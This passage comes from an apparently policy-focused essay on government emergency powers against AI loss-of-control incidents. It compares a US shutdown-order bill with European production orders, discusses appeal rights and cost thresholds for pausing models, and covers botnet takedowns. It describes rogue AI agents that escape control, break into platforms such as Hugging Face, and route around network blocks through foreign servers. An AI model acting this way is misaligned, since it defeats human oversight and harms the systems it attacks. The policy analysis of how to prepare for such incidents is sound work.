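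Vermeer concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis so that they have agreed local and national measures to use instead of a single, risky global one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing now in resilience, which means leaving an AI fewer systems to attack. Patching and replacing insecure devices would do this and help against ordinary criminals even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

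### Objections to powers granted in advance

A power that works within hours can also do damage within hours, as Microsoft's faulty botnet action did in 2014. A mistaken order against a widely used AI system could disrupt hospitals or banks. The more an order costs, the surer officials should be before issuing it. To take invented figures, if a brief pause costs $10 million and might prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, it is worth ordering when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. If a shutdown costs $500 million, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Officials therefore need milder options that they can justify when disaster is less likely.

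The American bill partly provides them. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and when the department writes its rules it would have to consider measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights so that it could restart the system after a mistake.

The bill's provisions for appeal are weaker. No judge has to approve the order beforehand. The company has 48 hours to ask the same department to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill gives its customers no such right. An audit and a report to Congress would follow an order, but they would come too late to help a business that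 had lost a system it depended on.

European production orders have more protection at the start because a judicial authority must issue or approve them, and Orrick notes that the rules are stricter for traffic and content data than for subscriber details. But in ComplexDiscovery's example, a prosecutor in Warsaw could order subscriber data from a provider in Dublin without any Irish authority reviewing the demand first. The provider would have eight hours to answer and could face a penalty of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover for not complying, so it would have little time or incentive to question a doubtful order.

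Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. The American bill sets no end date for a shutdown order. The FBI's warrants against Emotet were short, so agents had to keep justifying the intrusion to a judge. Adding a similar limit to the bill would be sensible if officials applied for renewals early enough to avoid a gap like the FBI's.

Stan reports that a competing proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies. That would keep a dangerous power away from the government, but a company would have to decide whether to shut down its own product. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September 2026.

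None of these powers reaches a server in a country that refuses to help, as Qakbot's operators knew when they moved their back end to Russia. Networks elsewhere can block traffic to such a server, but an agent can route around the block through machines in other countries. A state may be more willing to help against an AI that threatens it too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents with natural and national disasters, and that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI in September 2025. China's planning suggests that both sides have officials who could agree on a contact point beforehand, though China might not share evidence with the FBI.

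Finally, governments may prepare for the wrong threat. The American bill followed a breach in July 2026, when an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have applied. It also wouldn't cover a worm like Guan and colleagues'.

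*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also have to prepare without knowing what will happen or when. It works through several plausible scenarios, including loss of control, to find gaps in the US government's ability to detect and respond to them. This approach favours preparations that are useful in many cases, such as contact points, evidence rules, decoy machines and rehearsals. A shutdown system for one company's models is still worth having, because it takes little effort to use and works within seconds if the threat is running on that company's systems.
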